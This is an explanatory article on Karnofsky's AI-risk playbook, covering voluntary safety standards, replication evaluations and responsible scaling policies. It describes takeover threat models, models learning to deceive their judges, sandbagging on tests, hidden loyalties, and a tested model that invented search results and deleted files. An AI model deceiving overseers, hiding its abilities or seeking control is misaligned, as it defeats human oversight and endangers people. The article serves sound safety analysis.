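# Standards and monitoring in philanthropic plans to reduce AI risk

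## Who wrote these plans, and what were they trying to prevent?

Standards and monitoring is an approach to reducing the risk that artificial intelligence causes a global catastrophe. It combines published conditions for building and deploying AI safely with ways to check whether developers meet them. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described a version of it in essays between August 2022 and June 2023. He listed it as one of four things that could lower the risk, along with alignment research, information security and a successful but careful AI lab.

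The essays are about frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, and the prospect of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky hoped that a few frontier labs would adopt a rough voluntary standard, that competitors would feel pressure to follow, and that governments would eventually make it law and enforce it abroad.

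### Open Philanthropy and its money

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky had also co-founded, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It used the name Open Philanthropy from 2014 until 18 November 2025, when it became Coefficient Giving. According to GiveWell (2017), it became an independent organization in June 2017. Its employees still worked mostly as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures at that point, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025).

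Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion. The total was around $2 billion in 2023, according to the introduction to an interview with Karnofsky that Podchaser transcribed. These sums cover malaria, farm animals, housing policy and many other causes as well as AI. The organization began funding AI safety in 2015 and says it "jumpstarted the field". It justifies spending charitable money on AI safety with an argument about incentives: the rewards for making AI more capable come quickly and go to the leading companies, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall largely on other people.

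Karnofsky shared the role of chief executive with Alexander Berger from mid-2021. Karnofsky noted in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI* (2023) that Berger ran more than half of the staff and the giving. Karnofsky's side included AI. The two of them decided together with Tuna and Moskovitz how to split money between causes, as Moskovitz explained in a comment under Karnofsky's announcement in February 2023. Moskovitz added that he expected spending on existential risks to rise, partly because the FTX Future Fund, another large funder of such work, had disappeared, and partly because he now thought advanced AI would arrive sooner than he had believed five years earlier.

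Karnofsky had a large say over grants, but his essays did not allocate money. He published them under his own name, on his blog Cold Takes and on internet forums where people who worried about AI risk argued.

### The feared outcome

Karnofsky mainly feared that AI systems would develop aims of their own and become able to overpower humanity, not that people would misuse AI. He argued separately that AI systems could gain this ability and that they could develop such aims.

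In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky asked whether AI systems could defeat humanity if they coordinated against it, leaving aside why they would. He thought human-level ability would be enough because there would be so many copies, whereas earlier writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had imagined a superintelligence that could out-plan everyone and invent new weapons. Training a large AI system costs far more than running it. Using cost estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, and assuming that the first human-level system arrived around 2036, Karnofsky calculated that its developer could use the computing power from training to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age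 population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware to run still more copies.

Karnofsky argued that people might not be able to stop the AIs by switching off the servers, because a large population of AIs could recruit or threaten human allies, rent property through them, or appear to be working normally while doing something else. He also argued that a balance of power among many companies and governments with AI would not help if the AIs sided with one another against people. This second argument depends on AIs built by rival developers cooperating against all of their owners. In this essay he assumed that they would, and left the reasons for later.

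Karnofsky gave the reasons in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, published on Cold Takes. He deliberately used "aim" in a sense that doesn't require desires. The chess computer Deep Blue aimed for checkmate because it calculated the results of possible moves and picked those that fitted a plan leading there. He then considered how developers train AI systems, largely by trial and error. The system tries something, a human or an automated judge rates the result, and the system changes to earn better ratings.

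Suppose a system answers a question honestly and correctly, but the judge holds a mistaken view and marks the answer down. The judge then rewards the next answer, which is false but matches the judge's view. Two rules could explain the ratings the system has received in training. One is to answer honestly and helpfully, and the other is to work out what the judge will believe and answer accordingly. The second rule scores just as well where the judge is right and better where the judge is wrong, so a long training run favors it. The same logic applies to a system that carries out plans instead of answering questions. Almost any ambitious aim is easier to reach if the system has more money and power and isn't shut down, so a capable system with the wrong aim would have a reason to seek control.

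Karnofsky concluded that disaster was likely by default if developers used such methods to build powerful enough systems and took no specific countermeasures. The levers are all meant to change that last condition. He noted that estimates of the risk ran from about 1% to about 99%, and his own was well inside that range. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, called the risk "serious but not inevitable".

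This account of training also makes safety tests harder to design. Penalizing the deception that testers catch may produce an honest system or one that deceives only where nobody will notice, and the test results look the same in both cases. Partly for this reason, later work on standards relies on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause great harm, such as copying itself and surviving without human help. It is easier to establish what a model can do than what it aims for, although a model that hides its aims might also hide some of its abilities.

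### The alignment problem and the deployment problem

The alignment problem is the technical question of how to make an AI system behave as its designers intend and not pursue dangerous aims of its own. Karnofsky distinguished it from the deployment problem, the question of what to do when powerful AI is near and some developers are less careful than others.

Karnofsky illustrated the deployment problem with a fictional company called Magma, a name he borrowed from Cotra. Magma is close to building transformative AI. If it goes ahead, its system may be misaligned and cause a catastrophe, which Karnofsky called "action risk". If it holds back, a less careful competitor may build transformative AI instead, which he called "inaction risk". Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, compared the predicament to a race across mined ground in which every runner wants to be ahead, but a single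 mine could kill them all.

Solving the alignment problem would not by itself solve the deployment problem. Karnofsky imagined that making a powerful system safe took only about 10% more effort than making a dangerous one. He still found the prospect nerve-wracking, because so many developers might skip the extra work. Others might steal a careful lab's model weights, the numbers produced by training, which would let them run the model without the lab's precautions.

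Standards and monitoring mainly address the deployment problem. A rule that several labs accept can reduce how much one lab loses by waiting, because the others have agreed to wait under the same conditions. It does not provide a method for building an aligned system.

### Nearcasting

As a grantmaker, Karnofsky also found it hard to say what anyone should do about AI, even though he believed it could make this the most important century in history. Many actions that would help under one theory of the future would do harm under another. Transformative AI might also be decades away, and nobody could describe what the world would be like by then.

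He got around this with the nearcast, a strategic analysis that assumes the key events happen soon, in a world much like today's. He took the word from "nowcasting", as when an election site estimates who would win if the vote were held today. In his main nearcast, Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year, using methods like those of 2022. It can delay for between six months and two years without a competitor overtaking it. Little else has changed, apart from additions such as a hypothetical international agency.

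A funder can use a scenario this concrete to see what would be missing when the time came. Magma would want tests that show whether its system is dangerous, security good enough to protect the weights, and some assurance about what its competitors were doing. None of these can be put together in a few months, which is a reason to pay people to start now. Karnofsky added that advance preparation would be most valuable if AI arrived soon, as it does in a nearcast, because the world would then have the least time to react. He also hoped to repeat the exercise every so often and learn from how the conclusions changed, though he did not think this was even a "good" feedback loop.

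He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects with hindsight. His scenario describes a nearly unchanged world that is only a year away from transformative AI, so progress must be about to become extremely fast, and he thought reality would probably differ from the scenario on this point. The assumption about delay seems at least as important. A lab with a year's lead has time to be careful on its own, but one whose nearest rival is only weeks behind needs a common standard much more and will find it much harder to get one.

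Karnofsky wrote one hypothetical story that ends in catastrophe and two that end well. *Success without dignity* says the good endings require a leading lab and a standards-and-monitoring organization to make "lots of good choices". He did not think everything depended on those choices, and saw a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field working on the risk hardly grew.

### From scenarios to standards, August 2022 to June 2023

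The nearcasting series began in August 2022, and the piece on how Magma might align its systems followed on 29 August. "Racing through a minefield" appeared on 22 December and presented the deployment problem to a wider audience. Two months later, Karnofsky wrote about what existing institutions could do.

Karnofsky addressed the labs first, in the Cold Takes piece *What AI companies can do today to help*, which he also posted on the forum LessWrong on 20 February 2023. The piece already lists the four levers. It also gives labs a sentence to complete: "An AI system is dangerous if we observe that it's able to ___", followed by the safety and security measures the lab would then take. This is an early form of an AI safety standard, a document that sets out which tests an AI system must undergo and which protections are required if it shows a dangerous ability. A lab's own published policy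 linking levels of AI capability to the protections they require is usually called a responsible scaling policy, or RSP.

Karnofsky was more cautious about involving governments. On 24 February, in *How major governments can help with the most important century* on Cold Takes, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that he expected them to play crucial roles eventually but was "honestly nervous" about most ways they could get involved at the time. His reason was that people still knew very little about what the key situations would look like. He had also told companies that they generally should not try to get governments to pay more attention to AI. Sam Ward, a reader who agreed with almost everything else in the companies piece, was surprised by this and replied that the technology sector's habit of playing down government was a bad fit for AI of this kind. Karnofsky's caution helps to explain why his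 sequence starts with voluntary commitments and leaves law for later.

Between those two pieces, on 23 February, Karnofsky announced that he would take leave from Open Philanthropy from 8 March, for about three months and possibly longer, to work directly on AI safety. Standards came first on his list. He defined them as written expectations that no lab will build or release an AI system that is too dangerous to the world, with systematic evaluations to judge the danger. Labs would enforce the standards on themselves at first, and governments might enforce them later. He wanted to help the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, and others write protective standards that major labs would still be likely to sign. He said he was going because he thought transformative AI was less likely than not to arrive within the decade but still too likely for comfort,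 and because he had always meant to build organizations and then move on.

The announcement drew an objection that people have raised ever since. A commenter using the name Ofer warned that companies could easily produce self-regulation designed mostly to look helpful and so keep governments from intervening, and that conflicts of interest would make this harder to see (Karnofsky's wife is president of the AI lab Anthropic). Karnofsky replied that he was only exploring options and giving advice without authority, and that he might decide he could not work on standards at all. Another reader, Nicholas Weininger, suggested that he study rules for other risky technologies, such as the DO-178C standard for aircraft software. In May 2023 Karnofsky publicly asked for case studies of standards in other industries.

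Karnofsky's June 2023 essay brings the four levers together. He called it a playbook rather than a plan because he thought success was possible even if some parts failed, and each lever could help somewhat even if people neglected the rest. He claimed no new ideas and said he leaned heavily on conversations with others, especially Christiano and Carl Shulman, a researcher he had already thanked for help with the argument about AI overpowering humanity. The August 2022 alignment piece credits the same two people and Cotra. The thinking behind the lever thus came from a small circle, one of whom worked for the funder.

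In 2024, Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, to continue working on which AI capabilities should trigger which protections. He had joined Anthropic by the time 80,000 Hours interviewed him for *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

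## What were the four levers, and how did they depend on one another?

Karnofsky (2023), in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, used the founding of a company to illustrate the difference between a plan and a playbook. A founder needs a plan because they have to get several things right that won't happen on their own. Karnofsky thought AI risk was different because the world might avoid catastrophe even with little further effort. He wanted people to try many things that could each improve the odds, and then do more of whatever worked.

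The distinction matters to a funder because money spent on one necessary step of a plan is wasted if another fails. If a plan has four such steps, each with an even chance of success, the whole plan works one time in sixteen. In a playbook, a grant can do some good by itself. Karnofsky thought most people could reasonably choose among the levers by asking which kind of work suited them.

Karnofsky asked of each lever whether a small improvement could noticeably raise the odds, and whether a large enough success could put the world in a very good position even if the other three levers were going poorly. He went through the levers again in an interview that Wiblin and Harris published as *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), adding that none of them was "binary", so a little progress on any of the four would help a little.

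### Are small improvements worth having?

Some people who worried about AI thought the odds were too poor for this approach. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that doubling humanity's chances would only take them "from 0% to 0%". He pictured the chance of success as an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so that extra effort at the bottom hardly changes anything. Karnofsky thought the world was on the steep part, where extra effort achieves most. In a footnote to *Success without dignity*, he defined a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding an AI takeover without much more work as more than about 10%.

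He argued that an AI takeover is a fairly specific event, so anyone who is nearly certain of it owes the others strong arguments. He had heard three main ones:

- AI systems might become far more capable than their supervisors so quickly that people never get to use safe systems of roughly human ability.
- It might be very hard to reach even human-level ability without ambitious, misaligned aims.
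- Attack might be so much easier than defense that a few misaligned AIs could cause a catastrophe even if aligned ones greatly outnumbered them.

Karnofsky found each of these plausible but less than 50% likely. If any one of them were enough to cause a catastrophe, and each had an independent 40% chance of being true, the chance that at least one was true would be 78%. His claim of a better than 10% chance of survival would still hold, but he would be much closer to the pessimists than the three separate estimates suggest.

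The disagreement affects what people should work on. Someone who expects failure without a miracle will try to buy time and support unusually brilliant people with unexpected ideas. Karnofsky also saw value in duller things, such as good communication and a good reputation with regulators. He suspected the pessimistic view suited people who preferred research to public relations, though he said he normally disliked making such accusations.

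Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, suggested a way around the dispute. He argued that if the pessimists are right, nothing anyone does matters much, so people may as well act as if Karnofsky is right. Karnofsky found this a little suspicious. He agreed with Yudkowsky that people should act according to the world they think they are in, and said he thought near-certain doom was unlikely.

Middling odds of survival don't imply that extra effort would change them much. Two forecasters who took the Magma scenario further gave Magma a 25% and a 56% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. They estimated that doubling the effort to reduce AI risk would change the relative level of risk by only 3% and 0.4% respectively. These are guesses with wide ranges, but they illustrate the difference between two claims that Karnofsky tended to make together, that survival is quite possible and that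 more work would make it noticeably more likely. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of things going well at roughly 50% even if humanity remained reckless, an estimate that concerns only the first claim.

### Alignment research

Karnofsky thought the first AI systems of roughly human ability might be easy to align or "fiendishly hard", and he couldn't tell which. If they were fairly easy, modest research could be enough to align them. Developers might find better ways to rate a system's behavior in training, for example by having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, so that deceiving the judge was rarely rewarded. They might also get better at adversarial training, in which they confront a system with temptations to misbehave. A system that could not tell fake opportunities to seize power from real ones would have a reason to behave well in both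 cases.

He also expected safe AI systems to take over much of the research eventually. This would be easier where people had already laid the groundwork, so early work might be useful later even if it solved little at the time. He was especially hopeful about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because a huge number of automated researchers could work on it.

A large success in alignment research would be a technique that worked on systems far more capable than humans and was cheap enough for any lab to use. Aligned AIs might then heavily outnumber misaligned ones, even with weak standards and poor security. Karnofsky thought such a technique was unlikely to arrive soon. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he said he was less excited about alignment work that companies would need to sell their products, because they would do it without help.

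### Standards and monitoring

For standards, a small success would be a rough voluntary rule that several labs adopted but could evade in various ways. Karnofsky thought even this would make it more troublesome to release a model that nobody could show to be safe. A large success would be a standard that governments copied into law and enforced abroad, making dangerous AI difficult and risky to build anywhere. Developers might still not know how to align powerful systems, but they would have more time and a stronger reason to invest in finding out. Less capable, limited AI might also become commercially competitive.

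He took seriously the objection that standards could slow careful labs and let careless ones overtake them. He hoped that careless labs would have trouble attracting staff and customers, which would slow them down or push them to adopt standards of their own.

### A successful, careful lab

The third lever was a lab that could compete with the leaders while caring much more about alignment than they did. Karnofsky thought even a moderately competitive one could help. It could spend its profits on alignment and standards, and work out good practices for governance and security, which other companies would find much easier to copy than to invent. Its staff would gain experience and credibility, and some might later become influential at other companies or in government.

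The large success was for a lab to lead everyone else by several months. The lab could then use the first AI systems of roughly human ability to do huge amounts of alignment research, or to produce convincing evidence of danger if alignment proved too hard. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that it mattered a lot what the first very powerful systems were used for. A developer in the same position could instead use them to build more capable systems as fast as possible, or to make a popular product.

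He called this the "trickiest and highest-downside" of the four levers, and its critics had several objections.

One problem was that nobody can reliably tell whether a lab's leaders will do the right thing. Until AI systems are dangerous enough to cause a global catastrophe, there is always an argument for moving fast now to stay relevant and do good later. Karnofsky knew of no failsafe answer, but he thought people's general impressions of which labs were more responsible contained some information, and that a supporter had to judge the leadership carefully. Two years later, by then working at Anthropic, he told 80,000 Hours that people who trusted a lab because of an "ironclad commitment" or a clever governance structure were setting themselves up for disappointment. He recommended looking at everything a company had done and comparing it with its competitors.

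Wiblin pointed out that some people wanted OpenAI to lead, while others wanted DeepMind or Anthropic, and that if each group helped its favorite, together they might only speed up the race. Karnofsky replied that all three might be better than the alternatives. People's opinions about which lab was best might also be somewhat accurate, so if 60% of safety-minded people joined one lab, 30% another and 10% a third, the result could still be good.

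A reader of one of Karnofsky's earlier essays worried that every company could see itself as the careful one, and asked how a company would know when to stop working on capabilities. Karnofsky agreed that this was a concern. He wrote that people who thought constantly about the risks should in theory be able to decide when to pause, but that making a pause more likely in practice would take work beforehand, including work on standards.

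The longest argument under the Playbook was about whether Anthropic had sped up AI development. One reader estimated that competition from Anthropic had brought transformative AI forward by three to five months, mainly by leading OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier. The same reader thought that a lab in need of investors and talent could not call too loudly for everyone to slow down. Karnofsky replied that an earlier product release doesn't bring transformative AI forward by the same amount, and that one lab adds little pressure when there are many. Neither had measured the effect. Karnofsky also admitted that he had been considerably more negative about this lever in mid-2022 than when he published the Playbook, because he had feared this kind of acceleration. He thought there was less left to speed up once ChatGPT was out, though he remained ambivalent.

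He had also suggested that a careful lab could keep its effect on the race small by never releasing anything more advanced than other labs had already released. His 2025 case for Anthropic seems hard to reconcile with this, because he said that many people thought it had the best models in the world, and that a company could do more for safety if its models were the most powerful or the most popular.

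Other critics argued that anyone who helps a lab build AI is part of the problem, whatever good the lab does. Karnofsky accepted that the world would be better if few people did this, but he didn't think that was possible. Most people working to advance AI did not share his worries, so they would not stop because he stayed out. In 2025 he guessed that if everyone who thought as he did left the field, progress would slow only slightly.

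### Information security

Security was the only lever for which Karnofsky didn't claim that a large success could make up for failure elsewhere. He wrote that the question of making up for other failures "doesn't apply so much here". The only exception he could imagine, which he called somewhat far-fetched, was an environment secure enough to hold misaligned AIs significantly more capable than humans.

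He did think small improvements in security could be very valuable, because a handful of excellent security staff might make it difficult and unreliable for a foreign state to steal a powerful system. Security work was also open to people without a background in AI, and he recommended it in *Jobs that can help with the most important century* to people who had security expertise or were willing to start in junior roles.

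Some people thought that protecting models from theft was hopeless. Wiblin suggested that even the greatest computer security effort in history might only raise the cost of stealing a model to a billion dollars, which is little to a country like China. Karnofsky answered that thieves can bungle anything that is really hard, and that a few failed attempts could take months. By the time they succeeded, the careful lab might have a better system. He also thought that to get the full benefit of a model, thieves might need the software around it and the procedures for using it as well as the weights. When Wiblin asked whether the safe option was not to train such models, Karnofsky replied that everyone in the world would have to agree to that forever.

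Karnofsky disagreed with people who saw no need for charitable help because rich AI companies could hire the security experts they needed. When Open Philanthropy was looking for one, he asked a security professional to watch for candidates. The person laughed and said that everyone asked for that, and that all the good people already had excellent jobs. Karnofsky also told Wiblin and Harris that a company could not "bolt" security on at the last minute, because it had to build the culture and working practices years in advance.

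In 2023 he had in mind the theft of a model's weights. By 2025 he thought it might be even more important to stop people or AI systems from tampering with a model, for example by giving it a hidden loyalty to someone. This can happen even if the weights are never stolen.

### How the levers depended on one another

Although Karnofsky wanted each lever to be useful by itself, his reasons for valuing them overlap a good deal.

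Alignment research could supply evidence for standards. Karnofsky imagined researchers taking an AI system that misbehaves and training it until the misbehavior seems to have vanished, then looking inside it and finding that it examines every situation for a chance to misbehave secretly. He thought a single convincing demonstration could greatly strengthen the case for standards. One reader wrote that such a demonstration would instantly put them in favor of emergency brakes. In the interview, Karnofsky compared this research to giving mice cancer in order to study the disease. Researchers would deliberately create a deceptive system too weak to do harm, then test whether their methods could detect and correct the deception.

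Standards would in turn reward alignment research. If labs needed strong evidence that a dangerous model was aligned before releasing or enlarging it, anyone inside or outside a lab who found an attractive way to provide that evidence could win a large financial "prize".

Standards also needed alignment research to succeed. In a comment that Karnofsky quoted in a footnote, Carl Shulman compared AI with nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Opponents had cut the use of both technologies by more than half, but the countries that kept using them did not come to dominate the world. AI was different because it was growing so fast. If the effective computing power behind it grew fourfold each year, a developer that ignored the rules could produce the same danger within one or two years, even with a sixteenth of the leaders' resources. Unless regulation could block a sudden explosion in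 AI capabilities, it would only buy time. Shulman thought an extra 3, 6 or 12 months were worth having because researchers might solve alignment in that time.

A careful lab could pay for both kinds of work. It would also employ people who knew the largest models well, and they were among the best people to design tests for dangerous abilities.

Security protected what the other levers had achieved. Someone who stole a model's weights would not have agreed to any standard, and could retrain the model to remove the safe behavior its developer had taught it. The theft could also wipe out a careful lab's lead. Standards could help by requiring good security before a lab released a dangerous model, and governments that enforced them could punish theft.

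These links support Karnofsky's view that small successes add up, since progress on one lever makes progress on another easier. But they count against his more ambitious claim that a large success on one lever could be enough. A lab with a six-month lead and poor security may have no lead at all, and strict standards without progress on alignment may only postpone the danger. Only a cheap alignment technique that worked on any system seems likely to be enough if the other levers failed, and only if developers used it.

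### From six headings to four levers

In "Racing through a minefield", Karnofsky had divided the field differently. He listed six kinds of action, and only some of them became levers.

| Heading in 2022 | What it covered | What became of it in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Technical work to make AI systems safe | Alignment research |
| Threat assessment | Measuring and demonstrating how dangerous AI systems are | Mostly part of alignment research |
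| Avoiding races | Deals between companies, from sharing safety information to mergers | No lever of its own; standards were to serve the same purpose |
| Selective information sharing | Choosing what to publish, what to share with a few and what to keep secret | Only the security part became a lever |
| Global monitoring | Company commitments, followed by law and action against dangerous projects | Standards and monitoring |
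| Defensive deployment | Using safe, powerful AI early to limit the danger from less careful developers | No lever of its own; part of what a careful lab could do with its lead |

The earlier list leaves out the careful lab because Karnofsky had assumed there would be one. Its six headings describe what cautious companies and governments should do. In the longer analysis behind them, *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, he assumed that both Magma and an international monitoring agency meant well, acted well and trusted each other. The Playbook is about what people can work on now, so it has to cover whether a lab like Magma will exist.

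The Playbook no longer gives threat assessment its own heading, but in July 2023 Karnofsky still called it probably the area most in need of more work. The longer analysis had suggested that labs could hold shares in one another, so that each would gain from the others' success, and "Racing through a minefield" had warned that such cooperation would have to comply with antitrust law. The Playbook does not discuss deals of this kind. When a reader complained that the Playbook ignored the AI race, Karnofsky answered that standards were the main way he saw to slow it down. He didn't think the world would halt AI development unconditionally, but he thought it might agree to halt systems that nobody could show to be safe.

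He later changed his mind about what drives the race. In 2022 he described two companies that would both "love to move slowly and be careful" but rushed because each feared the other. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that this explained almost nothing about AI, because too many developers did not want to slow down. This strengthens his case for a careful lab, since the others would not stop if it withdrew. But it makes a voluntary standard harder to achieve, because a developer that doesn't want to slow down gains nothing from its rivals' promise to do so.

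The Playbook also leaves out the most extreme step in the longer analysis. There, Karnofsky considered whether a careful lab should ever deploy an AI system that carried a real risk of catastrophe because others were about to deploy a more dangerous one. He thought this should be "a true last resort" and warned that a lab would naturally be biased toward thinking the world was better off if it acted first.

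### Philosophical progress

Another reader of the Playbook pointed out a danger that none of the four levers addressed. AI might advance technology, and so create new ways to make serious mistakes, faster than it improved people's judgment about how to use it. This could happen if developers aligned systems of roughly human ability that were much better at making AI more capable than at aligning the next generation or helping people cooperate. The reader proposed research on making AI systems better at philosophy.

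A second reader doubted that a lack of philosophy was the problem. This reader thought that conflicts mostly arise because people believe they are competing for limited resources, and that the remedy is to find arrangements that benefit everyone. The first reader replied that Russia had gone to war in Ukraine despite its trade with Europe, apparently because its leader cared more about national greatness than material comfort.

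Karnofsky agreed that this was a major concern. He said he had focused on misalignment because the forum's readers did, and that somewhat adapted versions of the four levers could help with this concern too, but he did not describe the adaptations.

The objection also applies to misalignment, because Karnofsky's hopes for a careful lab depended on AI systems doing alignment research. If they were better at capabilities research, a lab with a lead of a few months could end up making AI more powerful faster than it made AI safe. He told Wiblin and Harris that there was "a lot to hate" about leaving so much of the problem to AI systems when everything would be moving very fast. He still thought it could work, because AI systems might do as much alignment research in those few months as humans would in thousands of years.

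## How was a voluntary standard supposed to change what an AI lab does?

Beth Barnes led the Alignment Research Center's evaluations project, which later became METR. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes (2023) gave two likely reasons someone might build an AI system that could destroy humanity. The builder might wrongly think the system was safe, or might know the danger but expect someone else to do something dangerous anyway. A good test would correct the mistaken belief. If every lab had agreed in advance on what to do when a system failed the test, each would have less reason to fear that a rival would go ahead.

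Karnofsky's Playbook contains an example of such an agreement. He called it "very hacky and imperfect" and said he was oversimplifying.

### The example standard

Under the example standard, a lab must act if its AI system seems able to replicate on its own "in the wild". Karnofsky explained in a footnote that a system meets this condition if, once it had its own weights, it could plausibly run thousands of copies of itself with tens of millions of dollars to spend, and could survive if a few private companies tried to shut it down.

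The definition assumes access to the weights, so a lab can't pass the test by keeping them secure. It also ignores whether the system would try to replicate. Replication doesn't require breaking into anything. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Karnofsky said a model could earn money from phishing scams or ordinary online piecework, rent a server, install a copy of itself there and have the copy earn more. Terrorists could direct a model to do this, so the test is relevant to misuse as well as misalignment.

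Barnes's team chose replication because many of the most plausible catastrophes from the next few generations of models included a stage where the model copies itself, gains resources and becomes hard to shut down. She also expected replication to come before some more extreme abilities. A model that can't edit its own program without wrecking it probably can't redesign itself. But a standard triggered only by replication would miss a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but couldn't replicate. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) therefore treats help with biological weapons as a separate danger with its own protections.

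Karnofsky allowed for three ways to decide whether a system "seems" able to replicate. An outside auditor could judge the system, or the lab could run its own tests while an auditor looked for flaws in them. The lab could also run the tests without an auditor, in which case only the risk of a whistleblower exposing false results would keep it honest. The example standard accepts this last arrangement, though it is much weaker than the other two.

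Once a system meets the definition, the lab may not deploy it and may not do any "significant scaleup", which roughly means building a more powerful one. If the standard only banned deployment, a lab could keep the dangerous model in-house and go on training larger ones, which someone might then steal. But Karnofsky soon found it hard to say what counts as larger. By July 2023 he had pointed out that a system can also improve through better algorithms, better tools or extra training on particular tasks. He had come to think the field wasn't ready for a detailed standard, and that companies might first have to propose their own tests and explain how they would know when to stop.

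The lab can lift the ban by giving strong assurances of both security and alignment. For security, reputable outsiders try to break into its systems. For alignment, the lab publishes its reasons for believing that the system is aligned, addresses the main reasons why this is hard to judge, and gives the public time to comment. Outside experts might also review the case. The security test has a fairly clear result, but the alignment case is an argument, and Karnofsky did not say who would decide whether it was good enough. METR's proposal is less strict about alignment. For a model that can replicate, it asks for very good security and leaves assurance of alignment for the longer run.

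### A lab follows the standard

Suppose Magma, the fictional company from Karnofsky's nearcast, has signed the standard and is training a new model. It saves copies along the way and has them tested. The testers connect each copy to a simple program that lets it run commands on a server and delegate parts of a task to new instances of itself. They train it to use these tools, then give it tasks it would need to do to replicate itself, such as building a convincing fake website or starting a copy of itself on a new server. They can't let it commit real crimes, so when it tries to scam someone, a human makes up the victim's reply.

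Barnes described tests of this kind in early 2023. The models she tested included text-davinci-003, then among the most capable available to the public. In one task, where it had to improve its own program, it searched a file, found nothing, and then wrote a summary of matches that did not exist. It also tended to delete all the files on the server.

Magma's model does much better. When the testers correct one of its mistakes, it finishes the task instead of making five new ones, which suggests it is close to managing alone. The testers also train it hard on the tasks to check that it isn't hiding its abilities. Barnes thought a model would have to be "pretty superintelligent" to avoid improving under such training. The auditor concludes that the model seems able to replicate.

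Magma now has to withhold the model and cancel its next, larger training run, though it keeps selling the previous model. It hires security testers, who gain access to the weights, and then spends months repairing its defenses. Meanwhile, its researchers write a public argument that the model is aligned. Reporting that the model has refused every harmful request isn't enough, because a model that behaves well only when someone is watching would refuse them too. If critics find a gap in the argument that Magma can't close, Magma can't release the model.

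By this point Magma has a business reason to solve alignment. Karnofsky hoped that leaders in this position would stop saying "We have a big safety team, what more do you want?" and start asking how much progress the team had made. He compared the effect with that of drug regulation, under which large drug companies have become very good at running trials and documenting safety because they can't sell a drug otherwise. He thought the drug regulator had sometimes been far too slow, as during the COVID pandemic, and he wasn't sure that AI needed as much caution as drugs, but he thought AI was being developed with almost no caution. The comparison is limited because a drug company that skips its trials is breaking the law, while Magma could leave the standard whenever it liked.

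### Why would a lab sign?

Karnofsky thought labs might adopt a standard out of self-interest as well as good intentions. Some leaders might think the standard was right, while others might want good publicity or a stronger defense against lawsuits. Important employees, customers or investors might prefer a lab that had signed on. A lab might also hope that its rivals would follow, because it would lose less by holding back a dangerous model if they held theirs back too. And a lab that thought regulation was inevitable might want the law to resemble rules it already knew how to follow.

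Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it would like all frontier developers to adopt policies of this kind, and that this had motivated it to publish its own in September 2023.

Barnes argued that signing should be easier than it looked, because any reasonable person would be happy to sign a commitment that only stopped them from building something that would kill everyone. She saw poor measurement and a lack of trust in auditors as the obstacles, and thought better tests would reduce both. She also thought people might more readily make promises that depended on a sign of danger they didn't expect to see soon. METR similarly hoped its own proposal would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry.

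This also means that outsiders learn little from a signature. A lab that signs because it expects never to fail the test has not shown what it would do if it failed. Karnofsky later accepted much of this. By February 2026, he worked at Anthropic and had led a rewrite of its policy. That month, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) discussed companies that had made such commitments to look good and had little real interest in reducing risk. He thought the commitments probably had little or no effect on these companies, which would probably abandon them once they became burdensome.

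### How holding out could become costly

The standard was meant to bind the labs that signed it and to push others to sign. Karnofsky expected that once several leading labs had signed, refusing would start to look odd. Some labs would still refuse, but they would tend to have worse reputations and more trouble attracting talent and customers, partly because advocates would campaign against them. He had seen something similar in farm animal welfare, where companies found it harder to hold out as others gave in. In Cold Takes he added that new AI companies would feel similar but milder pressure from potential employees and investors.

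Karnofsky was not troubled that some companies would act responsibly only for the publicity. If good behavior brings good publicity, then enough people care about AI risk to make it worthwhile, and companies would behave better still if more people cared. But if few people cared, a company would lose little by refusing to sign on to a standard. In 2026 he wrote that the pressure on companies to match a competitor's good work depends on how concerned people are about AI risks in general.

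Wiblin doubted that everyone would join. He said that Meta, whose AI work he associated with the researcher Yann LeCun, took a different attitude from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and he asked whether the least worried lab would run ahead. Karnofsky replied that not every lab had to join at the start, since others might join later under peer pressure or governments might make them. He thought that even if nobody else joined and the leading labs dropped the standard after a few years, those labs would have had better reasons to work on safety in the meantime.

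This reply doesn't address a weakness in the cascade. The pressure to join is strongest before any model fails a test, when the promise requires little of a lab, and it may weaken once a failure obliges the labs that signed to withhold their best systems. Before a failure, a lab that refuses to sign takes some damage to its reputation and gains almost nothing. Afterward, it can sell its best systems while the labs that signed can't sell theirs. Customers who disapproved of the holdout may then find that it has the better product, and ambitious researchers may want to work on it.

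Writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Karnofsky also warned against pressing companies too early to follow even voluntary standards, because people understood the main risks so poorly. By 2026 he put less hope in companies competing over the text of their policies. He thought it more likely that some companies would do good work because they employed people who believed in it, and that the others would then feel pressure to match whatever outsiders could see.

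### Would labs game the standard?

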